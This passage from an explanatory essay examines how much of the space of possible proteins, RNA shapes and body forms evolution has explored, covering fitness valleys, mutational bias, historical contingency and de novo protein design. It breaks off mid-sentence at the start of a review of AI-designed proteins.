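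Some useful proteins may still lie outside the network. In *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), Maynard Smith compared them to the words ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE, which lead to one another but to no other words. An editor's note to that essay gives a formula for p, the share of working proteins that evolution cannot reach:

p = e^(−(1 − p) × fN)

If an average of two neighbours work, about 20% of working proteins are unreachable. If five work, fewer than 1% are.

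This formula holds only if working proteins are scattered at random, but real ones are clustered. Vila (2020), in *About the Protein Space Vastness*, cites an experiment on a fluorescent jellyfish protein in which about a quarter of single changes did not harm the glow. With 1,000 neighbours, fN would be about 250. Evolution can then move far among versions of the same protein but may still find no path to a different cluster.

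Buchholz, Fademrecht and Pleiss (2017), in *Percolation in protein sequence space*, looked for signs that the clusters are connected. They grouped the known members of six large protein families by similarity and counted the groups of each size. There were many small groups and a few huge ones, in roughly the proportions expected of a network that spans its space, according to percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered points join up. They conclude that existing proteins form one network, and that the gaps will close as biologists sequence more proteins. The evidence is indirect because known proteins rarely differ by a single amino acid, so the researchers had to extrapolate from looser definitions of a neighbour. It also covers only proteins that evolution has already produced, so it cannot rule out useful ones in regions that evolution never reached.

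Even a connected path may be hard to follow. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* applies a model of mutation and selection to the four-letter words. OPUS leads to ARTS through ONUS, ANUS and ANTS, but these words have so few meaningful neighbours that an evolving population would hardly ever get from OPUS to ARTS.

### Has life tried every protein that matters?

Maynard Smith ended his 1970 paper by asking what fraction of the network of functional proteins had been explored by evolution. Dryden and colleagues answer that, for practical purposes, evolution may have explored all of it. They consider the figure of 10¹³⁰ possible sequences misleadingly large, because most differences between sequences don't affect what a protein does.

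Their argument has three premises. The first is that a protein needs far fewer than 20 types of amino acid. The simplest version has only two types, those that attract water and those that repel it, so a chain of 100 amino acids has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, meaningfully different sequences. If only the 33 or so positions on the surface matter, the number drops to about 10¹⁰. Dryden and colleagues cite working proteins that researchers have made from a few types of amino acid, and thousands of bacterial proteins that recognise short stretches of DNA. The recognition regions of these bacterial proteins have almost no sequence in common, although the number of possible targets is limited.

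The second premise is that the chain can be shorter. Many proteins consist of separate units called domains, some with only about 50 amino acids. A chain of that length reduces the space to about 10⁶⁵ sequences, even with all 20 types of amino acid.

The third is that life has produced an enormous number of sequences. The upper limit is 4 × 10⁴³. Dryden and colleagues get a lower limit of 4 × 10²¹ by assuming a billion bacterial species, each with 1,000 unique genes.

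The table divides these two limits by the size of the space under different assumptions. "Enough" means at least as many attempts as sequences.

| Types of amino acid | Length | Possible sequences | Share at the upper limit | Share at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 10¹³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |
| 20 | 50 | 10⁶⁵ | 4 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 20 | 33 | 9 × 10⁴² | enough | 5 × 10⁻²² |
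| 8 | 50 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 3% | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 3 | 100 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.008% | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 3 | 50 | 7 × 10²³ | enough | 0.6% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | enough | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 246 | 10⁷⁴ | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁵³ |

The paper overstates some of its results. It states that at the upper limit life has explored every sequence of length 50 with eight types of amino acid, and of length 100 with three, but its numbers imply that life has explored only 3% and 0.008% of them. The lower limit also seems to contain an error. Dryden and colleagues describe one changed sequence per species per year, which gives 4 × 10¹⁸ sequences. Their figure of 4 × 10²¹ would require all 1,000 genes in each species to change every year.

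Even if evolution has made enough attempts to cover every sequence, it may not have tried them all. If it drew sequences at random, with as many draws as there are sequences, repeats would leave 37% of them untried. Evolution mostly tries near-copies of what already exists, so it probably leaves many more untried. A single trial also reveals little about how useful a sequence could be, because a protein that is useless to a bacterium in a hot spring may be valuable to one in a cow's stomach.

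The first premise is the most important, and the evidence for it is mixed. Some working proteins are known to need only a few types of amino acid. But Dryden and colleagues can shrink the whole space to 2¹⁰⁰ only if amino acids of the same class are interchangeable, which is a much stronger claim. Vila objects that swapping one water-attracting amino acid for another can matter in haemoglobin, and cites work showing that two types are too few to reproduce the way natural proteins fold. In *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains*, researchers randomised a small protein domain using two different limited sets of amino acids. Three rounds of selection enriched working versions made from one set, but five rounds did not do so for the other. A small set can therefore be enough, but it matters which amino acids are in it.

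Hatton and Warr (2018), in *CoHSI III*, dispute the second premise. The median protein has 246 amino acids in archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria) and 350 in organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants. Even with only two types of amino acid, chains of these lengths have 10⁷⁴ and 10¹⁰⁵ possible sequences, so they call the claim about chains of 100 an overstatement. Dryden and colleagues could reply that a long protein consists of several short domains, which evolution could try separately. With two types of amino acid, each domain in a protein made of five 50-amino-acid domains has only about 10¹⁵ possible sequences. But a domain that works alone may not work when attached to four others, so this is like testing every setting of each of the robot's parameters without testing the combinations.

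### Later estimates

Vila agrees that 10¹³⁰ is far too high and proposes about 10⁹ working sequences for a protein of 100 amino acids. The main constraint is stability. Because a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one, many mutations would make it unfold. But Vila calculates the 10⁹ figure separately, by assuming that one change occurs every two years, that nearly all changes are harmless, and that life has lasted about a billion years. This measures how many steps evolution could have taken, not how many sequences were available. Vila notes that the same method would give 10¹¹ if one change occurred every day.

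Other researchers accept Dryden's upper limit but reject the conclusion. Buchholz and colleagues compare the limit, 10⁴³ sequences, with the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible for a medium-sized protein and call the explored part infinitesimal. Currin and colleagues state that evolution cannot have sampled every sequence that might have a biological function.

If evolution had filled the space available to proteins, distantly related proteins should by now be as likely to become more similar as less similar. Povolotskaya and Kondrashov counted changes in each direction in 2010 and reported that proteins are still spreading out. *Proteins* (2019) reproduces the pattern in a simple physical model of protein evolution, in which working genes form a very sparse but complex set. It also notes that the 2010 data covered only distances far below the maximum, so they do not show where the expansion would end.

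### How common are working proteins?

Biologists can estimate what share of the space works from a random sample, just as testers can estimate the robot's failure rate. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) made six trillion proteins, each with 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that bind to ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They attached each protein to the RNA that encoded it so that they could pass the mixture over a surface coated with ATP, keep what stuck, copy its RNA and make more of the same proteins for another round.

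They found four kinds of ATP-binding protein, apparently unrelated to each other or to any protein known in nature. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports their estimate that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ has any given biological activity. This is higher than the observed four in six trillion, presumably because the procedure loses some of the proteins that work. Since there are about 10¹⁰⁴ sequences of this length, roughly 10⁹³ of them would bind ATP. Life could have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, but would have needed only about 100 billion random attempts to find one that binds ATP.

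The estimate is uncertain. Brem notes that the early proteins seem to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP, so the proteins alone might do worse. Keefe and Szostak improved the best protein through further rounds of mutation and selection, and it binds ATP tightly. However, *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* reports that it stays folded and dissolved only at a high concentration of the molecule it binds. Binding ATP is also easier than most of what proteins do in cells.

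Adamala and colleagues describe a search for "never born" proteins, sequences that evolution has never tried. The researchers made libraries of up to a billion random chains of 50 amino acids and added an enzyme that cuts unfolded proteins more easily than folded ones. They examined 75 of the survivors and studied the best two in detail. Both were significantly folded, and their predicted shapes did not closely resemble any known protein structure. This suggests evolution has missed some structures, although the shapes were computer predictions and the researchers had not shown that either protein did anything useful.

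More demanding functions seem to be much rarer. Ferrada and Wagner (2010), in *Evolutionary Innovations and the Organization of Protein Functions in Genotype Space*, cite estimates that perhaps one sequence in 10,000 folds stably, one in 10²³ forms an enzyme like chorismate mutase, which helps make amino acids, and one in 10⁶⁴ forms a working domain of beta-lactamase, which breaks down antibiotics such as penicillin. At Dryden's lower limit, random draws would have had about a 4% chance of finding a chorismate mutase. Even at the upper limit, the chance of finding the beta-lactamase domain would be about 4 in 10²¹.

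But bacteria do make beta-lactamase. Either the estimate is much too low or, more likely, evolution reached the enzyme by modifying proteins that already worked, as Maynard Smith described. A protein's rarity in the whole space is therefore a poor guide to whether evolution can find it. Both estimates also refer to one structure with one function, and a different structure may do the same job.

### Raup's map of shells

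Whole bodies are harder to count than proteins, since nobody can list every possible body. Shells are an exception because many of them grow according to a simple rule. In *Geometric Analysis of Shell Coiling* (1966), the palaeontologist David Raup treated a shell as a tube that widens as it winds around an axis. Besides the shape of the tube's opening, he used three numbers:

- W, how many times larger the spiral becomes with each full turn
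- D, the distance from the axis to the inner edge of the opening, divided by the distance to its outer edge
- T, how fast the tube moves along the axis, which makes a shell tall or flat

Each combination of W, D and T is a point in a cube, and Raup had a computer draw the corresponding shells. Ammonites are mostly flat coils, so their T is near zero. Many snails have a higher T. Clams have a very high W, which makes each half of the shell look more like a bowl than a spiral. The main groups of real shells occupied separate regions of the cube, and most of the rest was empty.

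An empty region can mean that the shape is impossible, that it is disadvantageous, or that evolution never reached it. Raup's numbers help identify the impossible shapes. Neighbouring turns of a flat spiral touch only if D × W is at most 1. With D at 0.5 and W at 3, for example, each turn leaves a gap. A clam needs such gaps, because tightly coiled halves would collide at the hinge and the shell could not open. A snail can coil tightly because its shell has no hinge.

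The turns of most ammonite shells touched, but a few had open coils, so the way ammonites grew did not rule out that shape. Open coils may be rare because a shell whose turns support each other is probably stronger and needs less material. Researchers can test such explanations by building models of the missing shapes and measuring how they break or move through water.

Showing that evolution simply never reached a shape is much harder. Researchers have to establish that the animal could grow the shape and would benefit from it, and then explain why no lineage evolved it. Maynard Smith suggested the wheel and the magnet as useful devices that bodies had failed to evolve. A form that would work well may also be missing because variation rarely produces it, as happens with some shapes of RNA.

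The proportion of the cube that is empty means little, because it depends on the scale of the axes. If W runs from 1 to a million, shells with W between 1 and 10 take up a sixth of a logarithmic axis but less than a hundred-thousandth of a linear one. The cube also includes only shells that follow Raup's rule, and leaves out the soft animal inside.

### Sequences, structures, functions or organisms?

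Much of the dispute over Dryden's paper comes from people counting different things. If we count sequences, evolution has explored almost none of the possible ones under any plausible estimate of how many it has tried.

Structures are different from sequences, because a huge number of sequences can fold into the same shape. Dryden and colleagues put the number of basic folds at a few thousand. *A Structure-Centric View of Protein Evolution, Design and Adaptation* compares the search to a random walk on an infinite chessboard, where you soon learn what share of the squares is white without visiting most of them. *A tractable genotype-phenotype map for the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* (2013) uses a computer model of how protein units assemble, in which most shapes could be found within a few mutations of a typical starting sequence. So evolution may have found most of the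 common structures. It could still have missed rare ones, since a walk of 10⁴³ steps would probably miss a colour that appears on one square in 10⁶⁴. The number of possible folds is also hard to estimate, and protein designers have made folds unknown in nature.

Functions are harder still to count, because what counts as useful depends on the organism and its surroundings. Dryden and colleagues argue that if evolution started again, it would produce organisms with similar proteins, because many routes lead to each useful function. But Ferrada and Wagner compared nearly 40,000 enzymes and found that different regions of sequence space contain different functions, so which new functions a protein can evolve depends on where it starts. Two evolutionary histories could therefore produce different sets of proteins, even if every function could be reached from some starting point.

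Dryden and colleagues limit their conclusion to molecules. Even if they are right, evolution has tried almost none of the organisms that the same molecules could make. Suppose a bacterium has 1,000 genes and evolution has already tried every useful version of each. With just two versions per gene, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible combinations. Even if all 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth had been replaced every day for four billion years, only about 10⁴² would ever have lived.

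## Why does evolution leave most of the space untried?

The space of possible genotypes is so large that evolution would have left nearly all of it untried, however it searched. But size doesn't explain why evolution found some designs repeatedly and others never, or whether the ones it missed would have been useful. Both depend on how the search works. Evolution moves in small steps from wherever earlier evolution left off, and produces some variations far more often than others. It also has limited time and keeps whatever reproduces best at the moment.

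### Crossing a valley

If a useful trait needs two mutations and each is harmful without the other, biologists say that the population has to cross a fitness valley. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* gives an example from RNA, a chain similar to DNA that folds up because some of its letters bond in pairs. Changing one letter of a pair breaks the bond, and changing the other as well can restore it.

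A population can cross the valley in one jump if both mutations occur in the same newborn. If each has a probability μ per generation, both occur together with probability μ², so a population of N individuals produces Nμ² double mutants per generation on average. For a million individuals and a mutation rate of one in 100 million, this is

Nμ² = 10⁶ × (10⁻⁸)² = 10⁻¹⁰

or one double mutant in ten billion generations. That is 27 million years for an organism with one generation a day, and more than twice the history of life for one that breeds once a year. If the trait needs three simultaneous mutations, the wait is another 100 million times longer.

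Even then, the double mutant would probably leave no lasting descendants, because most new mutants, including useful ones, die out by chance. A mutant that reproduces 1% faster than its rivals has only about a 1% chance of founding a lasting lineage, so the expected wait for a successful double mutant is a trillion generations.

The wait is shorter if several pairs of mutations would help. *Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* multiplies Nμ² by the number of fitter genotypes two mutations away. A gene of 300 letters has 403,650 double mutants. If 100 of them are fitter, the population waits a hundredth as long as it would if only one were. In one simulation, where an escape was likely about once in 1,000 generations, a population stuck on the fifth-best sequence reached the second-best by a double mutation in generation 757.

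A population can also cross in two separate steps if the first mutation does little harm. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long this takes in organisms that reproduce without sex. Suppose the first mutation has no effect on its own. The number of individuals that carry it then rises and falls by luck, and most such lineages vanish within a few generations. But about one in T lasts for T generations and grows to about T individuals, which gives the second mutation about T² opportunities to occur. At each opportunity, the probability of a double mutant that lasts is μs, where s is its advantage. A lineage is therefore likely to succeed if T² reaches 1/(μs). With a 1% advantage, T is 100,000, so about one neutral mutant in 100,000 leads to success:

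chance of success ≈ √(μs) = √(10⁻⁸ × 0.01) = 10⁻⁵

The population produces a first-step mutant every 100 generations, so the expected wait is about ten million generations instead of a trillion.

If the first mutation reduces reproduction by a fraction δ, selection prevents its lineage from growing much beyond 1/δ individuals. The chance of success then falls to about μs/δ. These formulas are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but they show how much depends on the harm done by the first mutation:

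| First mutation | Chance that its lineage succeeds | Expected wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs only together with the second | – | 10¹² |
| Reduces reproduction by 10% | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| Reduces reproduction by 1% | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| Reduces reproduction by 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁹ |
| Has no effect | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ |

In a population much smaller than 100,000, a neutral first mutation usually spreads to every individual by luck before the second one occurs. The wait is then about 1/μ, or 100 million generations, almost regardless of population size.

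Sexual reproduction can shorten or lengthen the wait for a trait that needs two mutations together. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher found in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* that a little recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes, can shorten this wait by up to several orders of magnitude. Frequent recombination lengthens it, because it separates useful pairs of mutations as well as creating them. If recombination is frequent and each mutation is clearly harmful on its own, the wait in a large population grows exponentially with population size, so the population will effectively never acquire the trait.

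These calculations give the time to cross a particular valley, but not how many valleys real populations face. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that very little is known about which landscapes are typical in nature.

### 18 routes out of 120

One way to find out is to test every combination of a small set of mutations. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in the gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Together, the five make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to another antibiotic, cefotaxime. Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations, measured the resistance of each, and found that only 18 of the 120 possible orders of mutation increase resistance at every step.

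The other 102 fail because four of the five mutations help in some combinations but not in others. For example, the mutation G238S increases resistance 16-fold on its own, but also makes the enzyme less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes the enzyme more stable. It has no measurable benefit in the original enzyme, but increases resistance another 23-fold if G238S is already present.

The 18 open routes are far from equally likely. If every helpful mutation has the same chance of spreading next, four routes account for half of all outcomes. Under the more realistic assumption that mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, two routes account for half. Weinreich and colleagues also applied their model to a second enzyme and found that at most 29% of the routes were open.

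Despite this restriction, a population that keeps climbing always reaches the best combination, because every other combination has at least one neighbour with higher resistance. The 102 closed orders may not be entirely closed, because Weinreich and colleagues assumed that each mutation spreads or vanishes before the next one occurs. The large populations in Weissman's model can pass through a step that has no benefit. A sixth mutation might also open a detour, but the experiment included only five.

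### Common shapes arrive first

Random mutations produce some phenotypes far more often than others because those phenotypes have far more genotypes. Biologists can measure this bias in RNA because computer programs predict fairly accurately which letters of a short chain will bond. This pattern of bonds, called the secondary structure, is a simplified description of the molecule's shape.

*The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) examines chains of 20 letters. About a trillion such chains are possible, and they fold into 11,219 shapes. Schaper and Louis simulated a population of 100 chains that started with one common shape, and recorded when mutation first produced each of the others. Of those other shapes, 8,638 were a single mutation away from at least one chain with the starting shape. The most common of these appeared within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations,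 over 42% of the 8,638 had still not appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than ten trillion generations.

In the simplest case, the median wait for a shape is

ln 2 / (N · L · μ · φ)

where L is the length of the chain and φ is the share of mutations that produce the shape. N · L · μ is the number of new mutations per generation. A shape that results from one mutation in 100 therefore appears ten million times sooner than one that results from one mutation in a billion. The simulated population was about 14 times slower than this formula predicts, partly because similar chains tend to have similar neighbours.

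Evolution may miss a better shape if mutation rarely produces it. In another simulation, with chains of 12 letters, two shapes were improvements on the starting one, but mutation produced one of them 45 times as often as the other. The more common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rarer one had a far larger advantage. If the environment changes before a rare shape appears, selection may never favour it.

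Natural RNA shows the same bias. Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution*, compared RNA from living organisms with two kinds of random sample. For one, they drew sequences at random and worked out their shapes, and for the other, they gave every possible shape an equal chance. Natural RNA closely resembled the first sample and differed greatly from the second. Chains of 55 letters have about four trillion possible shapes, but roughly 0.1% of them account for about 75% of both the sequences and the natural shapes.

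In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) grouped similar RNA shapes into broad types and counted how often each type occurs. For chains of 126 letters, a large database of natural RNA contained 68 of about a trillion possible types. For 55 letters, it contained 63 of about ten million. They then drew five million random 55-letter sequences, which produced 183 types, including all 63 natural ones. Across the lengths they studied, between 1,000 and a million random sequences were enough to find essentially every natural type. Types that occurred more often in the random samples also tended to be more common in nature, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95.

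This is good evidence that bias largely determines which RNA shapes occur in nature. The main analysis used the same software to predict the shapes of natural and random sequences, so errors in the software could make the two look more alike. But the researchers found similar patterns in a second database of shapes determined by comparing related sequences. Grouping shapes into broad types also hides details that selection may have influenced. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* reports that machine-learning programs can tell longer natural sequences from random ones by small differences in features such as loops and bonds.

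RNA shapes are much simpler than bodies, so the bias may matter less elsewhere, but researchers have found it in several other models. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* studies biomorphs, the branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins evolved on a computer, and describes a similar bias towards simple forms in models of protein complexes and a gene network in yeast.

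### The effect of history

A population can only modify the genotypes it already has, so its past affects what it can reach. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that this past matters only if mutations interact. If each mutation had the same effect regardless of earlier mutations, the earlier ones would not determine which later ones are useful.

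The best-known example comes from an experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski, who has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* growing separately for decades. Their environment contains plenty of citrate, a carbon source they originally couldn't use. Blount and colleagues (2008) reported that one population evolved the ability to use it after 15 years. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that it was still the only one after 30 years.

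The one success in about 345 population-years might have depended on the population's history, or it might have needed only one extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any of the twelve populations at any time. Lenski's team regularly freezes samples, so researchers can test this by restarting evolution from different dates. If history matters, bacteria from later samples should acquire the ability more readily. Blount and colleagues concluded from such replays that earlier mutations had made the ability easier to evolve.

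Starr, Picton and Thornton (2017) took an ancient protein that had evolved a new function and searched for alternatives to evolution's solution. They found other solutions that also worked.

The starting point can still determine which solutions evolution can reach. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* describes laboratory experiments that evolved both modern proteins and reconstructions of their ancestors. The desired function evolved readily from both if the proteins started with similar abilities. But the mutations depended strongly on the starting protein, and some ancestors could reach functions that modern proteins could not. The paper recommends that protein engineers start from several proteins separated by long periods of evolution rather than just one.

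### Climbs that take too long

Even without valleys, a population may never reach the top of its landscape. Kaznatcheev (2019) and Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) studied landscapes on which finding an optimum takes infeasibly long. This can happen when there is no slope to follow. If only one sequence of 100 DNA letters is useful and the rest are equally useless, selection can't guide a population towards it, so the population must find it by chance among 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possibilities.

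It can also happen if the slope is too long. Imagine a genome made of on/off switches, with a single path along which each step slightly improves reproduction. Everything off the path is worse. With one switch, the path goes from off to on. To make it longer, we add two switches and build a new path in three parts:

1. Follow the old path with both new switches off.
2. At its end, turn on the new switches one at a time.
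3. Follow the old path backwards with both new switches on.

Each additional pair of switches roughly doubles the length of the path. With 101 switches, the path contains about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ configurations. A population that takes one step a day would improve every day, but the climb would last about nine trillion years.

The top of this path is also two mutations from the bottom, because the first and last configurations differ only in the final pair of switches. At the mutation rate used above, a population of a million would produce that double mutant about once in ten billion generations, which is much less time than the climb would take. A path whose sections are further apart would rule out this shortcut too.

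Nobody knows how often real organisms face landscapes like these. Even if they are common, they only make an optimum harder to reach. A population on the long path still becomes better adapted with each step, so its descendants might function very well long before they reach the optimum.

### Present advantage

Selection favours genotypes that reproduce well now, regardless of what they might lead to later. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled a population that can either acquire a small immediate benefit or cross a fitness valley to a larger one. It can't do both, because individuals that combine mutations from the two paths do badly.

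Suppose a population of a million can acquire either a single mutation with an advantage of 1%, or a pair with an advantage of 10% whose first mutation is neutral. With a mutation rate of one in 100 million, Ochs and Desai's formulas imply that a single mutation that will spread occurs about once every 5,000 generations. A neutral mutation that will lead to the better pair occurs about once every 1.6 million generations. The smaller benefit is therefore more than 300 times as likely to come first. The neutral lineage also typically needs another 20,000 generations or so to acquire its second mutation, which increases the single mutation's lead. Once the single mutation has spread, the better pair is no longer a simple two-step improvement.

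Ochs and Desai call a population "greedy" when it takes the immediate benefit, and find that populations of intermediate size are the greediest. In small populations, a neutral or slightly harmful mutation can spread to every individual by chance. Very large populations contain so many mutants that the better pair of mutations may appear before the single beneficial mutation has taken over. Increasing a population's size can therefore, at first, make it less likely to find the better solution.

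Competition may also have mattered for the bacteria that evolved the ability to use citrate. The title of Leon and colleagues' paper describes the innovation as contingent on "maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides". A lineage with the potential to evolve citrate use could die out first if a rival gained a more immediate advantage.

Unlike Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, evolution does not directly reward novelty. A new form survives only if it reproduces well enough or by chance. Changes in the environment can partly make up for this, because a form that was a local optimum in the old conditions may have better neighbours in the new ones.

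### Evidence that good solutions are within reach

Other evidence, however, suggests that evolution can reach good solutions surprisingly easily, partly because populations can change their genotypes without losing what already works. Maynard Smith's networks of working proteins depend on this, and Schaper and Louis's RNA model shows how much it helps. One mutation can turn a chain of 20 letters into at most 60 other shapes. But about 460 million chains with the same starting shape form a connected network, and mutations from somewhere in that network lead to over 75% of all possible shapes. A population that drifts through the network gains access to new shapes without giving up the old one.

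Such networks exist because similar sequences tend to have similar shapes. Dingle, Schaper and Louis calculated that in chains of 55 letters, a mutation is about a trillion times more likely to leave a shape unchanged than a random sequence is to have that shape.

*From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) describes simple models of protein folding in which most sequences don't work and the networks are tiny and mostly disconnected. Evolution in these models can hardly produce anything new. But the problem disappears in models that also include how proteins interact with one another, with genes and with other molecules. This suggests that a search that looks hopeless at one level of biology can still succeed at another.

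Local optima may also be less of a problem than they seem. Papkou and colleagues (2023) studied a landscape of over 260,000 genetic variants and found that it was rugged but easy to climb. Even with many peaks, most populations will do well if uphill paths from most starting points lead to high peaks and low peaks trap only populations that start close to them. The study is strong evidence that a rugged landscape need not trap evolution. But nine letters of DNA have 262,144 possible sequences, so this landscape is tiny compared with that of a whole gene, let alone a trait that depends on many genes.

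Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions, also suggests that useful designs are not hard to find. *Evolution*, an essay arguing that evolution is predictable, gives the example of the flagellar motor, which turns the filaments that some microbes use to swim. This rotating machine evolved independently in bacteria and archaea, although Maynard Smith thought that bodies had failed to evolve the wheel. Bacteria and archaea also adapted independently to extreme heat and very salty water.

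*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that separate populations of starving bacteria adapted in very similar ways, even though the benefit of some mutations often depended on earlier ones. If many populations acquire the same first mutation, they may have the same options for the next.

Convergence doesn't necessarily mean that evolution found the best solution. The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself, occurs throughout the living world and has repeatedly emerged in laboratory experiments that select random RNA for this ability. Dingle, Schaper and Louis argue that it recurs mainly because it's easy to find. It has three stacks (groups of neighbouring bonded pairs), which is close to the most likely number for a random chain of 55 letters. The average across all possible shapes of that length is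 about ten. RNA with ten stacks might cut itself just as well, but mutation rarely produces it.

Repeated discoveries are therefore a poor guide to how much of the space evolution has covered. They suggest only that the search has found most of what it reaches easily, as when a fuzzer keeps finding the same paths.

### Good enough or best?

Of the five causes, biased variation limits coverage the most, at least in RNA, but it may do little to stop evolution from finding shapes that work. Dingle, Schaper and Louis suggest that many of the common shapes are good enough for most purposes, and that selection then improves the details of the sequence. If they are right, evolution could leave 99.9% of shapes untried and still produce the RNA that organisms need. It might still miss shapes that work better, but nobody has searched the rare shapes thoroughly enough to know.

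History mainly limits coverage when many solutions are equally good, as the alternatives found by Starr and colleagues suggest. It limits quality if a function can be reached from only a few starting points. The very long climbs described by Kaznatcheev and Chatterjee matter most when the goal is to reach the optimum. Organisms usually only have to outcompete rivals that are no closer to the optimum than they are.

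Fitness valleys and selection for immediate advantage are the clearest obstacles to reaching good solutions. They can keep a population from a design just two mutations away, however much of the rest of the space it explores. Their effect is strongest when the intermediate steps are harmful, when several are needed, or when an easier improvement is available. Weissman and colleagues give citrate use as an example of a trait that could need several mutations with no benefit on their own. Citrate was available to all twelve of Lenski's populations from the start, and after 30 years eleven still couldn't use it.

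## Does planned design reach what evolution missed?

A geneticist who wanted Lenski's other eleven populations to use citrate wouldn't have to wait for the right mutations. She could read the genome of the population that succeeded and write the same changes into the others in one step. This would work even if the intermediate stages were useless or harmful, because no bacterium would have to pass through them. She could also add a gene from an unrelated organism, or prepare the bacteria for a food they won't encounter until next year. Bacteria do sometimes pick up genes from other species, but nothing selects those genes in advance for their usefulness.

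These abilities don't guarantee a better design. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, ask when people can realistically hope to improve on the human body. They start with a challenge to any proposed improvement: if it is so good, why haven't we already evolved it?

One acceptable explanation for why evolution missed an improvement is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. A brain that used even more might have been a disadvantage when food was scarce, but could be an advantage now. Another explanation is that our goals differ from what selection favours. For example, many people want a convenient way to switch off their fertility, even though it reduces reproduction.

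The remaining answers are limits on evolution itself. Some traits take longer to evolve than the time available, and others, such as diamond teeth, may be beyond biology altogether. Adding two carbon atoms to a diamond takes about 20 times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that we may still have an appendix because a smaller one is more likely to become inflamed. Shrinking it gradually would therefore do harm even if having none would be better, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once.

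If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspecting a hidden drawback. This is sensible, but plausible stories about our ancestors are easy to invent and hard to test. Proteins allow a cleaner test, because a designer can choose a structure not found in nature, build it and check whether it is stable.

### Folds that nature lacks

A protein's fold is the overall arrangement of the helices and strands in its chain. In *Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy* (2003), Kuhlman, Dantas and colleagues described their design of Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold not known in nature. They alternated between choosing a sequence to suit a structure and predicting the structure the sequence would adopt. When they made the protein, it folded and was extremely stable. Its crystal structure differed from the design by about 1.2 ångströms, less than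 the length of a typical carbon-carbon bond.

Top7 proved that evolution had left at least one workable fold unused. Minami, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of novel αβ-protein folds through de novo design*, tried to find out how many more there are. They studied proteins that contain a sheet of strands lying side by side. The n strands of a sheet can appear in n! orders, and each strand can point up or down. Turning the whole sheet round doesn't create a new pattern, so the number of patterns is

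n! × 2ⁿ/4 = n! × 2ⁿ⁻²

or 96 for a sheet of four strands. Many of these are physically awkward. Minami and colleagues therefore derived rules from known proteins, such as that a connection between two strands should not jump over too many others, and that two connections should not get in each other's way. Of the 96 patterns, 43 obey all the rules. Nature uses 35 of them, while the other eight are either absent (four) or very rare (four).

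Minami and colleagues designed 60 proteins with these eight folds, and 28 folded properly, including at least one for every fold. They worked out the detailed structure of one protein per fold, and all eight closely matched the designs. One of the eight contains a knot that researchers had long considered impossible.

For sheets of five to eight strands, the same rules allow 12,348 folds that nobody has observed, compared with about 400 known in nature. This extrapolation is less certain than the experiment. If fewer than 69% of the permitted folds were buildable, the chance of eight successes in eight attempts would be below 5%, but this calculation treats the eight as a random sample. They all come from the smallest sheets with any folds missing, and larger sheets may be harder to build. The rules may also be too strict, since 16 of the 53 four-strand patterns that break them are reasonably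 common in nature. Minami and colleagues regard 12,348 as a lower limit.

The experiment tested whether the proteins fold, not whether they do anything useful. Minami and colleagues suggest three reasons why nature lacks these folds: early life happened to use others and kept reusing them, evolution hasn't had enough time, or the folds are unsuited to what organisms need proteins to do. Only the first two would mean that evolution had missed something valuable. Four of the eight proteins lost their structure gradually when heated instead of all at once, a possible sign of a drawback.

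### How often do designed proteins work?

Designers have since begun to choose functions as well as shapes, mostly with AI models trained on known proteins. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, review the results, including these:

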